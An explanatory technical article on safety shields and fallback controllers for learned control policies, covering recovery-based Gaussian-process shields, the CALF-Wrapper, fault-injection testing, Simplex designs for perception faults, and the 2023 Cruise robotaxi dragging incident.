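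If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 2 + 12.5 + 1 = 15.5 metres, but the monitor still switches at 13. In the worst case, the wall is really 12 metres away and the car travels 2 of them before the brakes respond. It brakes over the remaining 10 metres and hits the wall at √(100 − 2·4·10) ≈ 4.5 m/s. Even if the position error is entirely in the car's favour, it hits at 2 m/s. The fallback still reduces the harm, since at 4.5 m/s the car has 20% of the energy it had at 10 m/s, but a count of violations doesn't reflect this because there is one collision with or without the fallback.

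The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. If the brakes work as specified and the fallback took over at exactly 13 metres, the measured distance left at any later speed v is 1 + v²/10 metres. Handing control back safely at that speed would require another 0.2v metres to cover the delay in the next handover. The learned controller therefore can't safely drive again until the car has stopped.

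### Certifying recovery before each step

For a car approaching a wall, one line of arithmetic gives the handover distance. Most machines have more variables, and their dynamics may be partly unknown. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the software learns the dynamics and checks before every step whether the machine can still recover.

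Their method starts from an *invariant set*, a region in which the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely. A state outside this set is recoverable if the machine can take one more action from the learned controller, then follow the fallback for up to N steps and reach the set, staying safe throughout. Random disturbances and sensor noise make this uncertain, so the definition requires a probability of at least 1 − ε. The learned action comes first because the monitor must check whether it can still intervene at the next step.

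The software predicts the route with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from examples and attaches a variance to every estimate. The variance is small near the examples and grows away from them. Here the function maps a state and an action to the resulting change in state, and the examples are the machine's past steps. The software feeds each prediction and its uncertainty into the next, which produces a series of ellipsoids, one per future step, that should contain the true state with high probability. The learned controller keeps control if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the fallback acts.

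Suppose the model predicts that a robot will come within 0.20 metres of a wall while it brakes, with a standard deviation of 0.04 metres. The default setting requires a margin of 3.82 standard deviations, or 0.15 metres, so the action passes. With less data, the standard deviation might be 0.06 metres. The required margin would then be 0.23 metres, which is more than the predicted distance, so the fallback would take over. A lack of data can therefore trigger the fallback just as a predicted close approach can, as it does with the robust shields that plan for the worst model.

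Goodall and Belardinelli train the policy inside the model so that the learner can improve even where it seldom gets control. The software starts from states the machine has visited and simulates 16 steps at a time without the fallback. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, the software ends it and gives no further reward. The policy can thus make its mistakes in simulation, though the simulation is only as accurate as the model.

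Anyone who reimplements the method should check the first predicted step, because the definition begins with the learned action but the algorithm's description mentions only the fallback when explaining the predictions. In the braking example, a safety check that starts with the fallback would pass at 13 metres, and the learned controller would then drive on for another step.

### How the risks of single steps add up

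The safety theorem guarantees that the probability of a violation within T steps is at most ε if three conditions hold. The fallback must keep the machine inside the invariant set under all disturbances and noise the model allows. The machine must start in that set, which must lie within the safe region. The tolerances ε_t for the individual steps must add up to ε.

The proof starts from a state where the fallback can keep the machine safe. Each time the check passes, the fallback has a route back after the next action with probability at least 1 − ε_t. When the check fails, the fallback takes the route that the last successful check certified. The probability that any of these routes fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

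A total risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps therefore allows 0.00001 per step. At 0.0001 per step, the theorem guarantees only that the total stays below 0.1. This approach is much better than a shield that caps each action's risk separately, because engineers choose the total first and divide it among the steps.

For a machine that runs indefinitely, the tolerances have to shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε/((t + 1)²π²) at step t. With ε = 0.01, the tolerance after 1,000 steps is about one in a billion, which requires a margin of 6.0 standard deviations, compared with about 4.3 for a constant tolerance of 0.00001. So the longer the machine runs, the stricter the shield becomes and the more the argument depends on the extreme tails of a learned model. The terms of their formula also add up to only ε/6, so multiplying it by 6 would use all of the allowed risk.

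A second theorem connects this result to the calculation with ellipsoids. It assumes that small changes in the state or action cause only limited changes in what follows, that the model's error bars are right with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the predicted states are close enough to a normal distribution. The chance of a violation is then at most ε + δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the bound is 6%, so reducing the per-step tolerance ε further helps little unless the model's error bars also become more reliable.

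The ellipsoids are also smaller than the theorem needs. The margin of 3.82 standard deviations comes from the normal distribution of a single variable, where it covers about 99.99% of cases on one side. With the four variables of a pole on a cart, an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.4% of the probability, and covering 99.99% would take 4.85 standard deviations. The one-variable figure does apply to a single straight limit, such as a maximum angle. But that limit has to hold at every step of the route, and a risk of 0.01% at each of 20 predicted steps can add up to 0.2%.

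Goodall and Belardinelli tested the assumption that predicted states are normally distributed by drawing 5,000 of them for each future step. On the obstacle course with the simplest layout, 13 of 21 steps failed the test, including all of the last nine. The deviations are small, and the researchers consider them mostly negligible. But a one-in-10,000 event occurs on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples, so the test can't show whether the model correctly predicts the rare events that the guarantee depends on.

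### Ten tasks, and one where the learned controller never acted

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each. They compared it with two kinds of method. MPS and its extension DMPS also check whether a fallback could recover, but they know the machine's exact equations, and they ran without noise or disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no fallback and only learn to keep the average number of violations low. The table gives results for five tasks at the end of training, with the estimated probability of staying safe in brackets:

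| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, with a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| One obstacle, in the way | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 (100%) | 11.3 (100%) | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |
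| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had a perfect safety record on all ten tasks after training. Its lead over DMPS on the obstacle courses is well within the standard errors (5.8 and 13.9 with one obstacle), but matching a method that uses the true equations is a good result. Safety greatly reduced the return on the first task, where the shielded controller earned a fifth of what CPO did.

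The model starts from a small set of random experience, and Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, while its error bars were still wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes good error bars, but the assumption fails when an engineer with a real machine most needs protection. Collecting the first data under the fallback alone would be safer, but those data would contain few of the actions the learner will later try. The learned policies were also still unsafe on their own at the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place.

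The guarantee is weaker than the measured safety record. Goodall and Belardinelli state a lower bound on the probability of a safe episode of 0.98 for most tasks and 0.90 for the hopping robot. These bounds match a tolerance of 0.0001 per step over 200 and 1,000 steps respectively, but the tolerance given with the results is 0.00001.

On the hopping robot, the fallback acted at every step. The robot never hopped, and it earned 1 point per step for staying upright, which gives the 1,000 in the table. The fallback was a linear controller that holds the robot near a standing pose, and the invariant set around that pose was so small that the check failed almost everywhere outside it. A safety score of 100% can therefore mean that the learned controller contributed nothing, so operators need to read it together with the intervention rate.

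No one proved that this small set was invariant, either. The software enlarged it step by step and tried 256 simulated runs at each size. Even if all 256 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%, but the theorem requires the fallback to keep the system inside the set every time.

The obstacle courses show the same dependence to a lesser degree. Their fallback brakes with a force proportional to speed, so it brakes more gently as the robot slows. On the harder courses, it needs about 0.77 units of distance to stop from top speed along one axis, compared with 0.29 at full braking force. The obstacles there are at most 1.5 units long, so the shield keeps the robot out of a good part of the course that it could use with a harder brake. An engineer who finds this kind of shield too strict should check the fallback before changing the risk tolerance.

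The method may be too slow for fast machines. With 20 predicted steps on the cart task, the calculation took 1.65 seconds, while a check that sampled 5,000 possible routes took 35.6 seconds. The description suggests that these are times for one decision. If so, even the faster method is too slow for a pole that falls over in about a second.

### Switching on the learned policy's own critic

Malaniya and colleagues use a much less demanding trigger. Their CALF-Wrapper needs no model of the machine, only the critic already trained alongside the policy by reinforcement learning. It works after training and changes neither the critic nor the policy. It also has a different purpose, which is to get the machine to a goal set, such as "pendulum upright", and keep it there. The fallback is known to do this, perhaps slowly, while the learned policy is faster but has no guarantee.

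The wrapper stores the best critic value so far, V_best, which starts at the value of the initial state. At every step t it applies these rules in order:

1. If the machine is in the goal set, the fallback acts.
2. If the critic's value for the current state is at least V_best + ν, the learned policy acts and the new value becomes V_best.
3. If not, the learned policy still acts with probability p·λᵗ, and V_best stays the same.
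4. In all other cases the fallback acts.

Suppose V_best is −300 and the required improvement ν is 10. At a state with a value of −295, the fallback acts unless the random rule intervenes. At a state with a value of −288, the learned policy acts, and the threshold then rises from −290 to −278. The name stands for "critic as Lyapunov function". Control engineers use Lyapunov functions, which fall steadily as a system approaches its goal, to prove stability. Here, the negative of the critic's value serves as the Lyapunov function.

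These rules ensure that the learned policy eventually stops acting. Each selection under rule 2 raises V_best by at least ν, but V_best cannot rise indefinitely. If rewards are never positive, no true value can exceed 0, so the software caps the critic's estimates at 0. If V_best starts at −1,000 and ν = 10, rule 2 can then apply at most 1,000/10 = 100 times. The random selections also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, the expected number is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After the last selection of either kind, the fallback keeps control and reaches the goal with the same probability as if it had started alone from that state.

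The argument holds even if the critic is wrong. A useless critic may cause the learned policy to be given control at bad moments, but this cannot continue indefinitely.

The fallback may have to wait a long time for enough uninterrupted steps to reach the goal. A hundred steps by the learned policy can split the fallback's steps into 101 separate stretches. If the fallback needs 50 uninterrupted steps and there are no random selections, the rules only guarantee such a stretch within the first 101 × 50 = 5,050 steps. The limit was looser still in the experiments. On the pendulum task, Malaniya and colleagues set ν to 0.0155, the range of the one-step reward inside the goal set. From a starting value of −100, this allows the learned policy to be selected about 6,450 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The critic rarely reached a new high, and this, rather than the counting argument,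 explains the good results below.

### The pendulum results

In the pendulum task, a motor has to bring a pendulum upright and hold it there. Malaniya and colleagues took three saved versions of the learned policy, with low, medium and high returns, and ran each one for 100 episodes. They varied how freely the random rule lets the policy act. The "conservative" mode switches that rule off, "guarded" aims for the learned policy to act on at least 10% of steps, "balanced" on 50% and "almost open" on 95%. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes that ended in the goal set:

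| Controller | Low: return | Goal | Medium: return | Goal | High: return | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Conservative | −372 | 100% | −254 | 100% | −215 | 100% |
| Guarded | −376 | 100% | −258 | 100% | −203 | 100% |
| Balanced | −675 | 72% | −482 | 94% | −220 | 100% |
| Almost open | −1,051 | 2% | −674 | 3% | −306 | 84% |
| Learned policy alone | −1,096 | 0% | −703 | 0% | −341 | 77% |

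With the best policy, the guarded mode did significantly better than either the policy or the fallback alone. It reached the goal in every episode, as the fallback did, and cut the cost by almost half. With the worst policy it did no harm, which is useful for an operator who can't tell in advance how good a policy is. PPO-Lagrangian was trained with a penalty for missing the goal and used without a fallback. Its best version also reached the goal in every episode (return −274), but its earliest version never did.

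In conservative mode, the fallback supplied 99.5% of the actions with the low-return policy, 92.0% with the medium one and 88.3% with the best. With the best policy, about 23 learned steps out of 200 raised the return from −373 to −215. The fallback percentages overstate how often the wrapper rejected the learned policy, because the fallback always acts inside the goal set. Even in the almost open mode, it supplied 59.6% of the actions with the best policy, most of them presumably to hold a pendulum that was already upright.

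The success rates below 100% don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the machine eventually reaches the goal. In the more open modes, a poor policy can keep control for so long that the episode ends before the machine gets there. The conservative and guarded modes reached the goal in all 100 episodes with every version of the policy, on the pendulum and on the other three tasks. Even so, the true failure rate for any one combination of mode, policy version and task could still be up to 3%.

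### Reaching the goal says nothing about the route

Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper has no mechanism that detects or prevents violations. In one of their tasks, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface and should avoid a contaminated zone, where it earns less reward. The fallback alone scored −660. With the low-return policy, the conservative mode scored −1,148 and the guarded mode −1,889. Some of the loss may come from slower routes, and some probably comes from more time in the contaminated zone, but the goal-reaching rate doesn't show either effect because it was 100% throughout.

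A high return doesn't guarantee that a policy usually reaches its goal either. On a task where a mobile robot can pick up a treasure before driving to its goal, the best policy had a return of 34.3 in the balanced mode and 34.0 in the mode one step more open, but the share of episodes that ended at the goal fell from 98% to 6%.

Malaniya and colleagues also prove a limit on the machine's average distance from the goal, and use it to derive a limit on the chance of a large excursion. The second limit is too loose for a safety case. If the average distance is at most 1 unit, the chance of ever being more than R units away during 200 steps is at most 200/R, which falls below 5% only when R exceeds 4,000.

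A more basic restriction of the theorem is that the fallback must reach the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, because the learned policy may leave the machine in any state. A pendulum meets this condition because a motor can always swing it up again, but an aircraft does not, since no controller can fly it after a crash. The theorem therefore excludes machines that the learned policy can wreck, which are the ones the Simplex architecture is meant to protect.

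### Noise in the critic

Malaniya and colleagues tested the conservative mode by adding new random errors to the critic's values at every step, with a standard deviation of 2, 20 or 200 times ν. The machine reached the goal in all 100 episodes at every noise level on all four tasks. The return changed little up to 20ν. At 200ν it fell from −560 to −658 for the underwater vehicle and from 23.4 to −22.3 for the treasure robot, but stayed about the same for the pendulum.

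The threshold is tiny, so even noise two hundred times as large is small on the pendulum. Its standard deviation is 3.1, while returns are in the hundreds. The test shows that the wrapper copes with small errors on that task, but not how it would handle larger ones.

The two tasks that did suffer ended up close to their fallback's own scores, −660 and −30, probably because of the stored maximum. A single large positive error makes V_best too high, and nothing lowers it afterwards, so real improvements no longer count and the fallback takes over. Random noise therefore pushes the wrapper towards the fallback, which is the right direction if the fallback is sound. A constant error has no effect below the ceiling, because it raises the current value and V_best equally. Errors that depend on the state are the harmful kind. If the critic overrates a region where the machine performs badly, approaching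 that region looks like progress, and the learned policy gets control there. The test did not include such errors.

It also gave both controllers and the critic accurate observations, so the result does not cover noisy sensors, which could mislead all three at once.

### What each trigger takes for granted about the fallback

| | Braking rule | Gaussian-process shield | CALF-Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
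| When the learned policy may act | The car can still stop | After one more learned action, the fallback could still recover | The critic reaches a new high, or a random draw allows it |
| What the fallback must do | Brake as hard as specified | Hold a known region indefinitely | Reach the goal from every state |
| Knowledge of the machine | Speed, deceleration, delay and error limit | A model learned from data | None |
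| Guarantee | No collision | Few violations, with a stated probability | The goal, eventually |
| Time per decision | Negligible | Possibly seconds | Under 0.3 milliseconds |

An undertuned fallback affects the three methods differently. The braking rule still works with weak brakes if the engineer has measured them and switches earlier. A sluggish fallback makes the Gaussian-process shield intervene more often, but the guarantee still holds if engineers computed the invariant set for the actual fallback. CALF-Wrapper never examines what the fallback would do, so it hands over control under the same conditions whether or not the fallback can reach the goal.

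All of them do worse when a fault develops later. Suppose the heated room has a ceiling of 0.82 and a fallback with K = 4 that rests at 0.80. Engineers have established that the fallback holds the room between 0.78 and 0.82, but the heater then develops an offset of 0.25, so the room settles at 0.85. Under CALF-Wrapper, with the 0.78 to 0.82 range as the goal, the fallback gradually takes over and never reaches that range. The Gaussian-process model predicts from new data that the room would end up at 0.85, but the check then fails and gives control to the fallback, which heats the room past its ceiling. The learned policy might have been able to cancel the offset. Detecting the fault only helps if something else can take over, such as a second fallback that doesn't use the same heater.

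The shield also allows for only a narrow range of sensor noise. The learned controller, the fallback and the check all use the same noisy reading, and the method assumes that the errors are random, average to zero and have a known size. In the cart task, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.001, about half a percent of the largest permitted angle. A sensor with a constant offset violates the assumption that errors average to zero, and the model can't be used to detect the offset because its training data come from the same sensor.

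An engineer who wants both guarantees could combine the two methods, using CALF-Wrapper to select the controller and the recovery check to block the learned policy when the route back is too risky. Blocking only replaces a learned step with a fallback step, so the number of learned steps stays finite and the goal-reaching argument still holds. The safety theorem also holds, because it covers any learned controller, including a wrapped one. But both arguments must then refer to the same fallback, which has to keep the machine in a safe region and also reach the goal from wherever the learned policy leaves it. A brake would not be enough, because it can keep the machine in a safe region but can't bring it to the goal.

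## Testing for faulty fallbacks and shared sensor failures

The safety arguments for shields and fallbacks depend on conditions that can stop holding in service. For example, brakes wear, and an accurate sensor can develop an offset. Tests on equipment that works properly can't show what happens then, so engineers use *fault injection*, in which they introduce a fault into one part of the system, normally in a simulator, and measure the effect on the whole.

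### One fault at a time, then two

The engineer first runs the complete system without faults to get a baseline. Each later test degrades one component and repeats the runs with the same starting states and random seeds.

| Component | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| Expert | Wrong gains; a constant offset in its commands |
| Shield's model | Wrong mass or braking force; crash probabilities that are too low |
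| Sensors | Random noise; a constant offset; a frozen reading |
| Fallback | A weaker actuator; a slower response |

The engineer needs to test each fault at several strengths, from one that operators would expect in normal service to one that should make the system fail. If the expert only guides training, the engineer has to retrain the learner for every expert fault, because a fault introduced after training has no effect. If one controller serves as both expert and fallback, the engineer has to introduce the fault in both roles at once.

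Five measurements are worth recording for every run:

- the number of violations
- their severity, such as the speed of an impact or the litres spilled
- the intervention rate
- the fallback rate, which is the share of steps at which the fallback had control
- the task return

The measurements are most useful in combination. If a sensor offset causes more violations but leaves the intervention rate unchanged, the shield is probably failing to detect the danger. If a wrong model raises the intervention rate but not the number of violations, the error makes the shield too cautious and reduces only performance.

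Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The valve on the 100-litre hot-water tank stays open for at least three seconds and lets in 2 litres a second. With a safety margin of 3 litres, the shield lets the valve open at gauge readings up to 90. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the tank holds 92 litres when the gauge reads 90, and it reaches 98 before the valve can close. If the gauge is right but higher water pressure raises the inflow to 3 litres a second, the tank reaches 99. With both faults it reaches 101 and overflows, which testing each fault alone would not reveal.

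Testing every pair of faults at every strength takes too many runs. Testing each pair once, with each fault at the greatest strength the system tolerated when that fault occurred alone, needs fewer. The table lists nine faults, which form 30 pairs across different components. With three strengths per fault, the plan has 27 single-fault settings, 30 pairs and a baseline. At 200 runs per setting, the total is 11,600 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator.

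### When every component reads the same gauge

Suppose the learned controller proposes a dangerous action on 1% of steps, and the shield misses 1% of dangerous actions. A dangerous action gets through on one step in 10,000 if the two errors are independent, but on one step in 100 if a single sensor fault causes both.

A fallback that reads the same sensor as the learned controller fails when that sensor does. Suppose a water tank's gauge freezes at 50 litres. The learned controller opens the inlet valve, the shield allows it, and a fallback that closes the valve at high readings never acts. A fixed safety margin doesn't help, because the error grows as long as water flows in. A monitor that checks only for noise also misses the fault, because a frozen reading has none. An engineer could compare the change in the reading with the expected inflow, or fit a float switch at the top of the tank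 that closes the valve without using the gauge.

Adding noise only to the learned controller's input can't reveal a shared failure. The engineer should test each sensor fault in three places: the learned controller's input, the shield's and fallback's input, and the raw signal before the software distributes it. If faults in the raw signal cause many more violations than faults in the other two places, safety depends on the components rarely failing at the same time, and they need separate sensors.

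### What a clean record is worth

If the true probability of a violation is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 runs, this gives 1.5%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
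| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, and only for the conditions tested. If the 200 runs came from four trained controllers, with 50 runs each, they provide only four independent observations of how often training produces an unsafe controller, and that rate could be as high as 53%.

Averages that trim extreme runs, such as the interquartile mean in the benchmark sweep, can hide violations. A safety report therefore needs the number of violations and the worst run alongside any average.

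### A second detector for obstacles the network misses

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults in perception. The learned controller is a neural network that drives a simulated car using camera images and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A separate safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data with a purely geometric algorithm. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

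This rule also sets a speed limit. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle half a metre tall within 20 metres. Ignoring any delay, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from at most about 14 m/s.

In Perception Simplex, an earlier design, the car stops whenever the network misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical. The safety layer has no lane information, so the car also stops for obstacles beside its lane. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores any that are farther away.

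To simulate a missed obstacle, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each test ten times:

| Controller | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Routes finished | Obstacle beside lane: collisions | Routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

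The safety layer works against this fault, although ten runs are a small sample. The lane information also makes the car much more useful. With an obstacle in the lane, the car could not finish the route under either safety design because the run ended as soon as it stopped.

A link in the other direction also sends the obstacle's position to the planner so that it can look for a way round before the car brakes. The network in the main test couldn't accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link in another simulator with a different planner. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, but they don't report the number of collisions.

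The lane information creates a new risk if both lane and obstacle detection fail. For example, if the network misses a parked car and also places the lane boundary wrongly, the safety layer may treat the parked car as being in the next lane. The car then only releases the throttle. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the probability of an unsafe action is

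- f₁ under Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with the network alone.

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but its size depends on f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 10%, 51% and 91%.

Bansal and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case because it covers only faults in obstacle detection. They treat lane detection as independent because neither function uses the other's output. However, both outputs come from one network and the same sensor data, so glare or a dirty lens could spoil both at once. They do forbid the safety layer from using any output that the network's obstacle detection depends on, since one fault there could disable the network and its check together. A fault in a shared sensor could do the same, but they assume that sensors never fail. The replay method can't test that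 assumption because it changes the network's actions and leaves the sensor data intact. The guarantee also requires obstacles to be stationary or moving away.

### Choosing between two fallbacks

A single fallback may recover from too few states, which forces the monitor to take control from the learned controller early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a delivery robot two fallbacks. Both steer the robot back to its path, which it must always stay within a metre of. One fallback has a target speed of 1 m/s and recovers from more states, while the other targets 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster.

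Before the robot drives, software computes the states from which each fallback can recover, for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor looks up the curvature ahead and predicts where the learned controller's action would take the robot. The learned controller keeps control if at least one fallback could recover from there. During a recovery, the robot may switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

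The injected fault reversed the learned controller's steering. In simulations that used the same equations as the recovery calculations, the robot never left the permitted band in 1,000 runs per setup, even though the monitor looked only one step of 0.05 seconds ahead. Those equations leave out effects such as wheel slip, and on the real robot the one-step prediction failed badly. The table gives the largest deviation from the path on circular tracks, with violations and fallback takeovers added up over three curvatures:

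| Prediction | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m (10 violations in 16 takeovers) | 9.5 m (9 in 20) | 10.8 m (8 in 12) |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m (13 in 24) | 2.3 m (14 in 18) | 2.0 m (9 in 16) |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m (0 in 41) | 0.94 m (0 in 45) | 1.11 m (3 in 43) |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m (0 in 25) | 0.68 m (0 in 21) | 0.58 m (0 in 24) |

The first row shows why tests should also degrade the shield's model. The 1,000 simulated runs without a violation put an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate in a world that matched the model, but that bound does not apply to the real robot. Looking further ahead compensated for the missing physics but made the shield take over earlier. Jäger and colleagues found the required horizon by trial, so it has no formal guarantee.

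With a 0.5-second prediction, neither fallback led to a violation when used alone, but combining them led to three. These occurred when the robot switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. If all three setups had the same violation rate, the chance of all three violations occurring in the combined setup would be only about 3.5%. Adding a fallback also adds a handover, which needs its own tests. Only the 0.75-second prediction had no violations in any setup, but its 70 takeovers are too few to rule out a violation rate of up to about 4% per takeover.

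The averages would not have revealed the problem. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip, one setup had a mean deviation of 0.64 metres while the fallback was in control, well inside the limit, but its largest deviation was 3.3 metres.

Jäger and colleagues also let a trained network drive the robot along an urban track three times, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the longest takeover lasted about a second. They excluded takeovers at the start and end of the track because they attribute those to discontinuities there.

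The two fallbacks differ in speed and steering settings, but they use the same position estimate. If that estimate is wrong by half a metre sideways, a robot that appears to be 0.58 metres from the path may be 1.08 metres away, and neither fallback can correct the error because it doesn't show up in their input. Detecting it requires an external measurement, such as the motion capture that Rober and colleagues used. The tests included no injected faults in the position sensors or the fallbacks, so they don't show how the design behaves when a fallback is faulty.

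### Stop, recover, replan, call a human

A different approach arranges fallbacks in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a learned model to rank several possible actions and a shield with no learned parts to reject unsafe ones. If the shield rejects them all, the robot follows four steps:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
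2. Recover, by reversing to the last state in which the shield allowed an action.
3. Replan, with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Call a human operator.

The robot is supposed to try the steps in order until one succeeds, but it is also supposed to be able to stop safely at any time. If stopping counts as success, the robot never reaches the second step. The engineer therefore has to define success as reaching a state with a permitted action and decide how long the robot may stand still before it tries something else.

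The claim that a safe stop is always available depends on a cautious model of the robot and a correct map of the free space around it. Zhong and colleagues exclude unmodelled loads, blind spots and soft obstacles. A heavy load, for instance, lengthens the stopping distance, so the robot may hit something the shield had calculated it would miss. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe stop. The second step, reversing, is safe only if the space behind the robot is still free.

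Zhong and colleagues ran the sequence only as part of the complete system, in simulated manipulation tasks. They did not test it on a real robot or inject faults into it. They call the frequency of each step an essential measurement but report only the total, so it is unknown how often the robot recovered by itself and how often it needed a human at the fourth step. The results below come from 600 episodes per setup:

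| Setup | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

A low collision rate can be misleading. In the last row of the table, choosing actions at random with a shield caused fewer collisions than ranking them carefully without one, but the robot completed only 31% of its tasks and had the highest stuck and fallback rates in the table. A robot that stopped at every step could avoid nearly all collisions but would be useless. When a supplier quotes a collision rate, an operator should also ask for the fallback rate and the share of tasks completed.

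Even the best setup collided in 3% of episodes, although the shield approved every action the system selected. Either the shield's assumptions failed in the simulator or some collisions involved contacts the shield doesn't check.

The paper's other results also warrant caution. Zhong and colleagues set each collision detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of collisions on one set of data. Each detector should then miss about 10% of collisions on similar data, but they report miss rates of 14% to 88%. They attribute the variation to testing on separate data, which could explain a rate of 14% but is unlikely to explain 88%.

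### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco when its fallback made a collision worse. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

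| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A wheel-slip fault ends the manoeuvre, and the robotaxi begins to slow down |
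| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

The decisive error was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi's response depended on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic. Because of the mistake, the software chose to pull over. It also had a map error. Cruise later acknowledged that the software had failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, and called this a contributing factor.

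The software misread the impact because of a shared perception failure. It diagnosed the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand, but the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar, so the software had lost track of her when it needed her position to choose a fallback. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly after the collision but did not classify or track them.

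Stopping in place would have been safer because any movement of the car could injure her further. Moving also offered little benefit, since the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise later updated the software and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the new version. The recall covered 950 units.

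A stop after the collision would not have prevented the first impact. Cruise described that impact as unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that braking when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided it completely.

Remote staff could not prevent the dragging either. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Calling a human works as a fallback only if the machine waits for a response. A check for wheel slip ended the manoeuvre by detecting the pedestrian's resistance, though it did not identify her. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

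A fault-injection test for this case would give the software the wrong point of impact, remove the pedestrian from its tracked objects and check whether the car moves. These are two separate faults on the list, but one obstructed sensor can cause both. A fallback should fail the test if it treats a missing object as evidence of free space. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception components explicitly report an unknown or degraded status in such situations. A car that received the status "pedestrian lost at impact" could then stay still until a person had checked underneath it.
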